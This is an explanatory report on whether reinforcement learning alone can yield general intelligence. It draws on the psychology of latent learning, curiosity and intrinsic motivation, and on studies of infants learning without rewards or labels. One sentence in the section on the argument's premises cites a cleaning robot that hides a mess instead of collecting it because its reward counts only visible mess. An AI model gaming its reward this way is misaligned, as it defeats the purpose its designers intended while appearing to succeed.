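# Reinforcement learning, general intelligence and how infants learn without explicit rewards or labels

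## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a method of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, poker and old Atari video games at a superhuman level. They disagree about whether the same method could produce general intelligence. One of the oldest arguments that it could not, at least on its own, is that small children grow into broadly capable people although nobody scores most of what they do.

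*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) lists four ways a toddler can learn about a new toy. The child may try things at random, watch another child and imitate, follow a caretaker's spoken instructions, or pause and daydream about what the toy could do. The feedback is mostly sight, sound and touch. When the child pulls a lever and something rattles, the child gets no score, and usually nobody says which lever was the right one to pull.

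A program learning a new video game also acts and sees the results on the screen, but it receives rewards as well. The BOLD article *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning* describes these rewards as "baked into the environment". The program receives them when it wins a hand, gains points or reaches the next round. It is trained to earn these rewards, and what happens on the screen matters only as a way of getting them.

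### Reward and return

In RL the program is an agent, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, such as jumping when there is a gap ahead and running otherwise. The reward is a single number that measures how good an outcome was, without indicating what the agent should have done instead. Points in a game are an explicit reward (much of the literature says extrinsic), because they come from outside the learner and belong to a task that somebody chose. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own observations, such as a small bonus whenever it sees something new or gets better at predicting what comes next. An infant who learns without explicit rewards may therefore still be learning from intrinsic ones.

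An agent that grabbed whatever paid best at the next step would play most games badly. RL therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ is the reward after the one following it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can pick up a coin worth 2 points on the first step, or ignore it and reach a chest worth 3 points on the third. With γ = 0.9, the coin gives a return of 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 and the chest gives 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so the agent does better to go for the chest. With γ = 0.5, the chest's return is only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the coin is the better choice. Because the rewards usually depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

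A reinforcement learning (RL) agent's objective contains only reward. If the designers want the agent to understand the game, or to cope with a different one, the rewards have to reflect that. An agent may still come to understand its surroundings, since understanding often helps it get reward, but only as a means to that end. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults learn what causes what, treats this as the main difference between RL and causal learning. Classic RL agents learn about their environment only to collect more reward later, whereas in causal learning the knowledge comes first and any practical benefit is a distant, indirect effect.

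### Labels, prediction and pretraining

A reward is a score for an attempt, whereas a label is the correct answer for a given input, supplied by someone else, such as the word "duck" attached to a photograph of a duck, or an expert's note that the right move at this point in the game is to jump. Training on labels is called supervised learning. A program that scores zero gets no such answer, only the information that this particular attempt got no reward.

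Self-supervised learning needs neither labels nor scores. The program predicts one part of the raw data from another, such as the next word of a sentence from the words before it, or the next frame of a video from the earlier frames, so the data already contain the correct answer. A program that learns in this way how its surroundings change, including in response to its own actions, has acquired a world model. A toddler who has learned to expect the rattle when the lever moves has something like a world model.

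Developers often combine these methods in sequence. Dupoux and colleagues describe the usual recipe as pretraining on large generic datasets, then fine-tuning on data closer to the intended use. Post-training is the narrower training that follows pretraining, and it may use supervised learning, reinforcement learning or both. Developers hope this sequence will produce transfer, which means doing better on a new task because of what was learned on earlier ones. For example, transfer has occurred if mastering one platform game halves the number of attempts an agent needs to master a second.

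In this argument, general intelligence means the ability to learn and perform a wide range of unfamiliar tasks with little task-specific training. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea as "a high level of preparedness for unforeseen challenges". The definition applies to the trained agent, not the training method, though people often confuse the two. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned to play many games very well, but its developers trained a separate player for each game. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord's description of MuZero as a general framework for training specialised intelligences. His guest Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, replied that the developers had never set out to make one agent for all the games. That may be true,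 but a method that has only produced a separate player for each game has not yet produced a general agent.

### Four premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument from infants looks like this:

1. Infants acquire general abilities without explicit rewards or labels.
2. RL needs a reward that someone has specified.
3. What an agent learns from a specified reward is costly to get and transfers poorly to new tasks.
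4. The comparison is fair, because infants have no hidden equivalent of reward training.

Therefore RL alone will not produce general agents.

"RL alone" means RL that starts from scratch and learns from explicit reward, with no pretraining on human data and no separate training in prediction. This is a strong restriction, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

Premise 1 makes two separate claims about infants: that they learn without labels and that they learn without rewards. One can accept either without the other. Sutton, a strong supporter of RL, was emphatic in his September 2025 interview with Patel that infants get no labels. They wave their hands and move their eyes about, and nobody supplies them with the correct movement. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he said. He took this as a point in favour of RL, because without labels, trial and error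 remains. The absence of labels therefore doesn't count against RL by itself, and the argument needs the absence of rewards too. Even if infants learn without either, this shows only that general ability can develop without rewards or labels, not that an approach using rewards must fail.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since the return is a sum of rewards and the rewards have to come from somewhere. In practice, the rewards are hard to specify. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it, because its reward depends on visible mess. The rules of a board game determine who has won, but Dupoux and colleagues point out that well-specified rewards are rarely available outside games. A defender of RL can answer that the designer only needs to specify a rule by which the agent generates its own rewards, not a reward for every task.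 That reply weakens the premise somewhat, but it also moves away from explicit reward.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which combines a claim about how efficiently RL learns with a claim about transfer. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, described the usual RL procedure to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps, whether actions or thoughts, before it proposes a solution. It learns nothing until that solution is graded, and training then applies the one grade to every step. One remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going partway through. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, though he thinks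 anything done with them could also be done without them, more slowly.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said today's models are like the first student, only more so. The comparison rests on an intuition about people, and it leaves open how much of the trouble comes from reward and how much from drilling one narrow kind of problem. Sutton sees poor transfer across deep learning as a whole. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel. He argued that nothing in the standard way of adjusting a neural network makes it generalise well, and that when a network does, researchers have usually tinkered with it until it did. If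 he is right, poor transfer is a real problem but gives little reason to single out RL. Premise 3 needs evidence that agents trained on reward do worse than comparable agents trained in some other way.

Premise 4 could fail in at least two ways. First, infants may have internal rewards. Sutton suggests that the reward for animals in general could be avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure, and he would add a component for understanding their environment better. Second, the reward training may have taken place before birth, over evolutionary time. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, raised this possibility with Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it cannot have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to record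 the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning more than knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed. Either way, the infant doesn't start from nothing, and an agent that does is at a disadvantage that has little to do with reward.

The premises also don't fully support the words "will not", because an expensive method can still work if someone is willing to pay for it. Read strictly, they support only the claim that RL alone won't produce general intelligence on any budget people are likely to have. Anyone who expects computing to become cheap enough can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

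### Something missing, or the wrong basis

Critics who argue this way draw one of two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that something must be added to RL, perhaps pretraining, a world model or intrinsic rewards. The strong conclusion is that RL is the wrong basis for a general agent, which should rely on some other kind of learning, with reward playing a minor part or none. The four premises concern RL alone, so at best they support the weak conclusion. To support the strong one, a critic must also show that maximising reward contributes little, or does harm, even once the missing pieces are in place.

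The earliest version of the argument is Turing's (1950) weak claim that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". Turing proposed building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He described reward and punishment signals almost as a modern textbook would, with reward raising the probability of whatever led up to it. He had tried the idea on a machine of his own and reported little success. He argued that if the teacher has no other means of communicating, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and who "would probably feel very sore indeed" by the end. He wanted to keep the rewards and add "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give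 orders.

BOLD's article also reaches the weak conclusion. It contrasts game rewards with children's learning and recommends building curiosity and a drive to influence the environment into artificial agents. A 2022 forum post drew the same contrast from the psychology of motivation. Its author argued that people value internally generated reward at least as much as external reward, and suggested that an AI that starts behaving as if it were rewarding itself might be showing signs of general intelligence. The author also moved towards the strong conclusion by asking whether anyone could build an agent that maximises nothing, but admitted not knowing the answer. One reader replied that designers can give intrinsic motivation to agents of any capability, so it can hardly be a sign of general intelligence. That seems right, but it doesn't address the contrast with children's learning.

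Zhou and colleagues are harder to place, because they present their work as a move away from external reward but still have their agent maximise reward. They call intrinsic motivation a "band-aid fix" because curiosity still ties an agent to the particular environment it is exploring. Yet one component of their proposed system maximises an intrinsic reward for how flexibly and controllably the agent can rework its own stored knowledge, and another uses that knowledge to earn ordinary task rewards. Dupoux and colleagues also keep reward, in an architecture that combines learning from action with learning from observation and uses a controller to switch between them. Karpathy sounds more radical when he tells Patel that people "don't really use RL, roughly speaking", except for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. But he recommends pretraining as the way to reach a point from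 which RL can work, which is again the weak conclusion.

The opposing view, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, holds that maximising reward suffices for general intelligence. Sutton is the obvious ally, but the agent he described to Patel doesn't fit the definition of RL alone. Besides a policy and a value function, it has a perceptual component, which tracks its situation, and a world model. He said the model is "not learned from reward" but from everything the agent senses as it acts and sees what happens, with reward a small but crucial part of the model. Someone who holds the weak conclusion could accept nearly all of this. They would still dispute whether the world model is part of RL or an addition to it, which is partly a question of terminology. The disagreement over human data is more substantial. Sutton thinks it is a mistake to start from a model that imitates people, while Karpathy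 thinks it is the only starting point that has worked.

### Why today's leading models don't settle it

Developers of the leading AI models of 2026 first pretrain them by self-supervision, mostly on text, and then train them further with RL. Karpathy's account to Patel of how the field came to this order is evidence for the weak conclusion. At OpenAI, years before large language models existed, he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because the reward was too sparse, meaning too rare to learn from. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a task on a web page, so it almost never receives a reward. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which already has useful representations of what is on the page and so succeeds often enough for RL to improve it.

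RL is a major part of training these systems, though. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that developers might by then be using more computing power for RL than for pretraining, an impression he had got from posts on Twitter. He also said that the resulting models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Critics of RL quote remarks like that one, and its defenders point to the same models' successes in mathematics and programming. Neither side can conclude much about RL from these models without further work, because a success may owe as much to the pretraining as to the reward, and a failure may come from either or from how the two interact. Clearer evidence has to come from experiments that vary one part of the training at a time, or from agents that learn without human text. At least one well-funded company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing RL without a language model at the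 centre. The London start-up, led by David Silver, who is known for AlphaGo, is building what Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls reinforcement learning "superlearners". It had reached a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

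## What the psychology of motivation found about learning without rewards

Psychologists were arguing about whether learning needs reward long before anyone built an RL agent. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories held that it does. These theories grew out of Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1911), which states that if an action leads to a satisfactory state of affairs, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. Psychologists call this process reinforcement, and RL takes its name and its simplest algorithms from the idea. Many of these psychologists thought reinforcement produced a set of connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

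### Drive reduction

The law of effect doesn't explain what makes a state of affairs satisfactory. Clark Hull, whose theory of motivation dominated the field in the late 1930s and the 1940s, proposed that a state is satisfactory when it reduces a drive. In Hull's theory, as Barto (2012) describes it in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, a lack of food produces hunger, hunger energises the animal, and eating reduces the hunger, which reinforces whatever the animal did to get the food. Thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain work the same way. Hull called these the primary drives. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the reduction of a primary drive, such as the click of a food dispenser, becomes rewarding too. This is called secondary reinforcement.

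With these two mechanisms Hull could trace every motive back to the needs of the body. According to *Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958), psychologists and sociologists commonly explained even love this way. On this view, a child loves its mother because it associates her with relief from hunger, thirst and pain. Harlow tested the idea on infant rhesus monkeys, which he separated from their mothers soon after birth. Each had two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. For half the monkeys only the wire mother gave milk, and those monkeys still spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Hunger can't explain that preference. But the experiment only adds the comfort of contact to Hull's list of rewards, and doesn't show a monkey learning without a reward.

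The same is true of several other findings that Barto lists against Hull. Animals eagerly eat food that meets no apparent bodily need, and animals that lack nothing will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. These findings also don't contradict B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, who kept reinforcement but made little use of drives. He defined a reinforcer as any event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, so his account could accommodate newly discovered reinforcers.

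To show learning without reward, an experimenter has to separate what an animal has learned from what it does. Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer (1971), who trained rats to run down an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than well-fed ones. Rats trained while hungry slowed down at once when they ran well fed, before they could have found out that the food was now less satisfying. They knew the alley as well as before, and only their motive for running had changed. Similarly, a rat that makes mistakes in a maze may know the way but have no reason to take it.

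### Latent learning

Hugh Blodgett tested this possibility in 1929. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. Some found food at the end from the first day. Others found none for six days, eating elsewhere after each run, and first found food in the maze on the seventh. Their errors fell only a little during the days without food, then dropped sharply right after they first found it. Blodgett called what had happened on those earlier days latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't yet show in performance.

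Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger version in 1930, using a maze with 14 choice points and three groups of rats. The always-fed rats found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily over 17 days. The never-fed rats improved slightly. The late-fed rats found food only from day 11, and their errors fell sharply on day 12. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook account, adds that over the last seven days these rats seemed to make fewer errors than the always-fed ones. Ormrod (2008) concludes that the late-fed rats had learned as much without food as the always-fed rats had with it, and that reinforcement may matter less for learning than behaviourists had supposed.

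The late-fed rats improved far faster than the simplest kind of RL agent, one with no world model, would have in their place. For ten days such an agent earns a return of zero on every route, so it has no reason to prefer any turn over another. When it finally reaches food, the reward raises its estimate of only the last choice before the food. On the next run, that higher estimate raises the estimate of the choice before it, and so on back to the entrance, one choice at a time. Tolman's explanation was that the rats had built up a cognitive map, a set of expectations about which place leads to which, and used it once there was somewhere worth going. In this report's terms, the rats had learned a world model without reward, and the food then gave them a reason to change their policy. That fits the agent Sutton described to Patel, whose model learns from everything it senses, better than it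 fits RL alone.

Behaviourists answered that the unfed rats were still rewarded. Reaching the end got a rat out of the maze, into the experimenter's hands and back to its home cage, where it could eat. Any of these might have slightly reinforced the correct turns, and the improvement of the never-fed rats suggests that something did. This alone doesn't explain the sudden drop in errors, so Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale added the step needed to explain it. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), a doctoral thesis on the controversy, Philip Jensen considered theirs the best of the reinforcement accounts.

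Their explanation uses Hull's idea that an animal's tendency to make a response equals habit strength multiplied by drive. Suppose that runs without food have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.6 and the turn into a dead end 0.5. If drive is 1, the two tendencies differ by only 0.1, and the rat often takes the wrong turn. Once the rat finds food in the maze, the maze itself begins to arouse a drive for food on top of ordinary hunger. If that raises drive to 5, the tendencies become 3.0 and 2.5, a difference of 0.5, and the rat makes far fewer errors although neither habit has changed.

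This is a good reply, but it agrees with much of what Tolman argued. On this account too, the rat learned before it found the food, and the food changed only its performance. The remaining dispute is whether some faint reward caused the learning. The evidence is harder to square with Edwin Guthrie's rival theory. He held that a reward matters only because it takes the animal out of the situation and so preserves its last response. If so, unfed rats should have performed as well as fed ones, since they too left each section of the maze after a correct turn, but they performed worse.

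Jensen's own experiments bear on the reply about leaving the maze. In the first, with 21 rats, one group explored a maze without food for three hours a day for two days, while a control group spent the same time in a smaller maze. Jensen lifted each rat out wherever it was when time ran out, so removal could not have rewarded it for taking the route to where the food would later be. He then put food in the large maze and ran 16 trials over four days. The explorers did better, by a margin that would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Meehl and MacCorquodale's account also assumes that a rat hasn't met food before in a similar maze, but Jensen had already fed all his rats in the small one. He thought the result was awkward for reinforcement theory.

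Jensen's next two experiments did not fit Tolman's account well. When he walled off the dead ends during exploration, the rats that had explored gained no advantage in the later trials. They also gained none in an open version of the maze that had no dead ends and offered many routes to the food. Jensen concluded that his rats had mostly learned to avoid dead ends, which confined them and soon stopped attracting them, and this is much less than learning a map. However, small experiments that find no difference are weak evidence, and Jensen favoured a theory developed by M. R. Denny, whose constant help he acknowledged. A behaviourist could also say that escaping a cramped dead end is rewarding. The result therefore doesn't undermine the finding that rats learn without food, but it suggests that they learn less than Tolman thought.

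The wider literature was just as inconsistent. Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review listed 76 references, and Jensen counted at least 30 more studies by 1957. Results agreed fairly well when rats ran or explored an empty maze before food appeared, but conflicted when rats passed food while full or thirsty and had to find it later when hungry. In the experiments with conflicting results, the rat had to notice something it didn't want at the time, which is what an infant would have to do to learn broadly without reward. Evidence for the cognitive map was also mixed. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues reported that rats whose usual path was blocked chose a new path leading more directly to the goal. Several later studies failed to replicate this, as Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*.

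Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He found persistent errors, including the claims that latent learning proved reinforcement unnecessary and that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results. Some books also wrongly attributed to Skinner the view that learning requires reinforcement. Tolman was himself a behaviourist. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Tolman, Edward C*, his colleagues searched hard for errors in his work, then accepted most of it and revised their own theories to fit. For the argument from infants, we can safely conclude that animals can learn useful things about a place without a reward tied to the task. The maze studies can't exclude every small reward, and they tested rats on the maze they had explored, so they provide little evidence about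 transfer.

### Puzzles, novelty and boredom

Tolman had questioned whether learning needs a motive at all. Other psychologists argued instead that Hull's list of motives was far too short. In 1950 Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle held shut by a series of fasteners. The monkeys received no food or water for opening it, but over many hours of handling it they learned to undo it without error. The researchers attributed this to a "strong and persistent manipulation drive". Introducing food disrupted the monkeys' performance.

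The monkeys got better at the puzzle, so the study is direct evidence of learning, whereas much of the work on exploration shows only what animals choose. It is also evidence that they learned without explicit reward, though it is harder to decide whether they learned without any reward. Each fastener moved under the monkey's fingers as it came loose, and if monkeys like making things move, every step was slightly rewarding. Harlow and his colleagues in effect accepted this when they postulated a drive.

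Barto reports several similar results. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A chance to explore can also reinforce other behaviour, as food does. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that psychologists had almost entirely ignored such activities until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations unsettled the theories of motivation at the time.

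The chance to explore kept its power as a reward even when no primary reward, such as food, followed it. A secondary reinforcer, which is rewarding only by association, loses its power unless the primary reward sometimes follows it. This is strong evidence that exploration rewards the animal directly, and against the explanation a follower of Hull might offer, that exploring became rewarding because it had led to food in the past.

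Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise and complexity attract animals, and argued that a moderate amount of novelty attracts them most because too much becomes unpleasant. William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise had found something similar in 1957. They put rats one at a time into a figure-eight runway, with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the walls of the other, and timed how long each rat stayed in each loop. To a running rat, the horizontal stripes look much the same all the way along, while the vertical ones flicker past. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. In a second experiment, one loop had horizontal stripes and the other had plain walls. The horizontal stripes were now the more complex option, and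 the rats moved towards them.

Dember and Earl attributed the shift to learning. As a rat gets used to a pattern, the pattern comes to seem simpler and then boring, and a slightly more complex one becomes the most attractive. A learner like this would always be moving on to harder material, without anyone setting it a curriculum. But the experiment measured only where the rats spent their time, not what they had learned about the stripes, so the learning is inferred from a change in preference.

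Tolman thought animals learn what leads to what all the time, whatever their motives, which supports the premise that infants learn without rewards. Berlyne thought surprise and novelty move an animal to act. This makes them something close to an intrinsic reward, so his view counts against the premise that infants have no hidden rewards. Both could be right about different parts of learning.

### Competence

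Once psychologists accepted that animals explore for the sake of exploring, the easy response was to add more drives to Hull's list. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopaedia article, describes a curiosity or exploratory drive as one popular proposal. Other psychologists suggested a drive for activity, because time in a running wheel could reward an animal for learning something else.

Robert White objected to this in a classic 1959 paper. Hunger comes from a bodily deficit and ends with a meal, whereas exploration has no such deficit and just tails off. Worse for the theory, an exploring animal seeks out novelty, so it seems to enjoy an increase in the supposed drive. If a low exploratory drive amounts to boredom, drive reduction leads to the absurd conclusion that boredom rewards exploration.

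White proposed instead to group exploration, manipulation and play under the heading of competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. He called the motive behind them effectance. He thought it occupies "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis", when the animal isn't hungry, in pain or otherwise in trouble. Karl Groos had made a similar point in a 1901 book on play, writing that we want "to be ourselves the producers of effects". A toddler who keeps pulling a lever to hear the rattle would be an example of this motive.

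Barto took from White the idea that an animal at play builds up a broad set of skills and later combines them to solve new problems. This ability is close to general intelligence as defined here. The idea also suggests why explicit reward might produce a narrower set of skills, since an agent that practises only what is rewarded has no occasion to learn others. But White was interpreting other people's experiments. He didn't compare the later abilities of animals that had played freely with those of animals trained for food, and the argument's third premise needs that comparison. He also regarded drive theories as incomplete rather than wholly wrong.

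Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built the idea into self-determination theory, which they set out at length in 1985. They later defined intrinsic motivation, in a passage Barto quotes, as "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (the sense of connection to other people). An external reward, such as a prize, can support people's sense of competence by showing them that they are good at something, but it can also undermine their autonomy by making them feel that somebody is controlling them.

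### When payment weakens interest

Deci had begun with an experiment, published in 1971, in which 24 students worked on Soma, a puzzle whose seven blocks fit together into many shapes. Each student came to three sessions. In the second, Deci paid half of them a dollar for every shape they completed. During each session he left the room for eight minutes, and an observer secretly timed how long the student went on with the puzzle when there were magazines to read instead. Between the first session and the third, the average time fell from about 248 seconds to 199 for the students he had paid and rose from about 214 to 242 for the others. With so few students, the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In a further experiment, Deci found that praise did not have the same damaging effect.

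Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a clearer effect in 1973. They chose 51 nursery-school children, aged three to five, who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in order to win a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later the researchers put the pens out in the classroom, and hidden observers recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing. It was about 9 per cent for the children who had drawn for the certificate, 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise. Since the surprised children kept drawing, the loss of interest came from drawing in order to get the certificate rather than from receiving it.

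Both experiments measured how people chose to spend free time once a reward had gone, not how much they had learned. A child who has lost interest in felt-tip pens can still draw. Critics of RL who cite these studies as evidence that reward produces shallow knowledge are therefore claiming more than the studies tested. The results do challenge a narrower idea, that human motivation is simply the pleasure of an activity plus the reward for it. If that were true, interest would return to its original level once the reward was removed. In these experiments it fell below that level, so the reward had apparently changed how much people enjoyed the activity, or at least how they saw it.

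Researchers argued for years over how general the effect is, using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who defended the behaviourist side, pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and found no overall loss of intrinsic motivation from rewards, and an increase from praise. The only harm they found was that people spent slightly less free time on a task after expecting a tangible reward merely for taking part. Behaviourists also objected that a prize counts as a reinforcer only if it makes the behaviour more frequent, and that experimenters who hand out certificates haven't shown that the certificates do this.

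Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They argued that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, where people had little interest to lose. On interesting tasks, they found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity. Rewards for taking part reduced this time by 0.40 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. Rewards for finishing reduced it by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Praise increased it by 0.33, though the effect was smaller for children than for college students. Tangible rewards also reduced motivation more in children.

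Cameron and Pierce replied in 2001, with Katherine Banko, that rewards raise interest in dull tasks. They accepted that rewards can lower interest in interesting tasks when the rewards are tangible, expected and only loosely tied to how well people do. By then the two sides disagreed less about whether the effect exists than about how much it matters and how often it occurs outside the laboratory. The best-supported claim is the fairly narrow one that an expected, tangible reward for something a person already enjoys tends to make that person choose it less often afterwards.

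### From grown rats to infants

Apart from the monkeys with the cloth mothers, hardly any of these subjects were infants. Philip Jensen's rats were between 90 and 150 days old, which is adult for a rat. Before their unrewarded exploration began, he had handled them daily for a week and fed them in the small maze on two days out of four. So they already knew a good deal about mazes and where food was likely to be, and had learned some of it from reward. Deci's students had spent years being graded in school. Even the youngest children in the felt-tip study were three, old enough to understand a promise.

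Barto notes that children start to explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to associate exploring with relief from hunger or pain. Berlyne thought it "less and less likely that this behavior could be a derivative of hunger" or of the other primary drives. This is evidence against the idea that infants explore because exploring has brought them rewards before. Evolution may still have made exploration rewarding from the start. Barto thinks this plausible because a cautious explorer finds more food and more ways to escape.

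## What infants learn without rewards or labels, and where they do receive them

Babies can't explore far in their first months, but they can listen and watch. They learn where words begin and end by listening. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a baby who hears "pretty baby" has no obvious way of knowing that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" isn't. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can work this out from the order of the syllables alone.

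They played 24 eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech with no pauses or changes of stress. It contained four made-up words, among them "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order, 45 times each. The only clue to the boundaries was how reliably one syllable followed another, which the researchers measured as a transitional probability:

transitional probability of Y after X = (times Y follows X) ÷ (times X occurs)

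Inside "bidaku", "da" followed "bi" all 45 times, a probability of 1. After "bidaku", any of the other three words could come next, so "pa" followed "ku" only about 15 times out of 45, a probability of about 0.33. A listener who tracks these probabilities can place a word boundary wherever they drop.

In the test, a three-syllable string repeated for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light. Infants listened to scrambled syllables for 8.85 seconds on average and to the made-up words for 7.97. A second group of 24 had the harder task of telling the words from "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. Part-words had also occurred in the stream, but less often. Infants listened to them for 7.60 seconds and to the words for 6.77. Both differences are small, but each would arise by chance less than 4% of the time.

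*Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (Aslin, Saffran and Newport, 1998) tested whether the part-words had stood out only because they were rarer. The test words and part-words occurred equally often in its stream, and infants still told them apart.

Nobody told the infants which strings were words, and nothing rewarded them for finding out. The lights blinked according to where the infant looked, but *Statistical Cues in Language Acquisition* (1996), a preliminary report on 16 infants by the same researchers, notes that the speech continued regardless. Even if the blinking was rewarding, looking at a light couldn't have taught an infant anything about the order of the syllables. *Statistical learning* (Aslin, 2017) calls this learning by "mere exposure".

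Natural speech is messier than this, but Bruna Pelucchi, Jessica Hay and Saffran found in 2009 that eight-month-olds from English-speaking homes could pick up similar regularities from recorded Italian. But Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler reported in 2010 that infants failed to pick out made-up words when the words differed in length. Tracking syllables is probably one of several methods that infants need for everyday speech.

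Infants also tune their hearing to the language around them. Dupoux and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Janet Werker and Richard Tees, who found that young infants can distinguish speech sounds from many languages. Between 6 and 12 months they get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at foreign ones. For example, most infants from English-speaking homes could at first hear the difference between two Hindi "t" sounds, but a few months later hardly any could. Infants who hear Hindi at home keep the distinction, so age alone can't explain the loss.

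Werker and Tees did use a reward in their test, showing infants an animated toy if they turned towards the loudspeaker when the sound changed. But the toy only gave infants a reason to show what they could hear, much as food gave Blodgett's rats a reason to take the right turns. The infants had already done their learning at home, where nobody rewards a baby for hearing the difference between two kinds of "t".

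Something similar happens with faces. At six months infants can tell one monkey's face from another's, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability. Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson found in 2009 that names could prevent the loss. They gave parents picture books of monkey faces to read with their infants over those three months. Infants who heard a different name for each monkey could still tell monkeys apart at nine months, while those who heard every face called "monkey", or heard no names, could not. Babies also hear names for the people around them, so labels may contribute to their skill with human faces too.

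### What a longer look means

Most of this evidence comes from differences in how long infants look or listen. If infants consistently attend longer to one of two things, they can tell them apart, but the difference doesn't show why they prefer one. Saffran and her colleagues said in their preliminary report that a preference in either direction would count as learning. Infants of that age usually prefer somewhat familiar sounds, but they may have heard the words so often that new strings would interest them more.

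Researchers who study infants' knowledge of objects usually make a stronger claim. They show infants a possible event and an apparently impossible one, and interpret a longer look at the impossible one as surprise. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have touched the box. In the impossible event, it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. The researchers concluded that infants knew the hidden box was still there and that the screen couldn't pass through it.

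But the full swing also contains more movement. Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the test in 1999 without first boring the infants, and found that they looked longer at the full swing even with no box in the way. They concluded that infants simply like to watch things move. This conflicts with Baillargeon's results, because her control groups showed no such preference when the box wasn't in the way. Total looking time is also a crude measure. *Infants' looking to surprising events*, a study of 8- to 11-month-olds who watched someone draw a coloured ball from a container, used an eye tracker because the path of an infant's gaze can reveal more than its duration.

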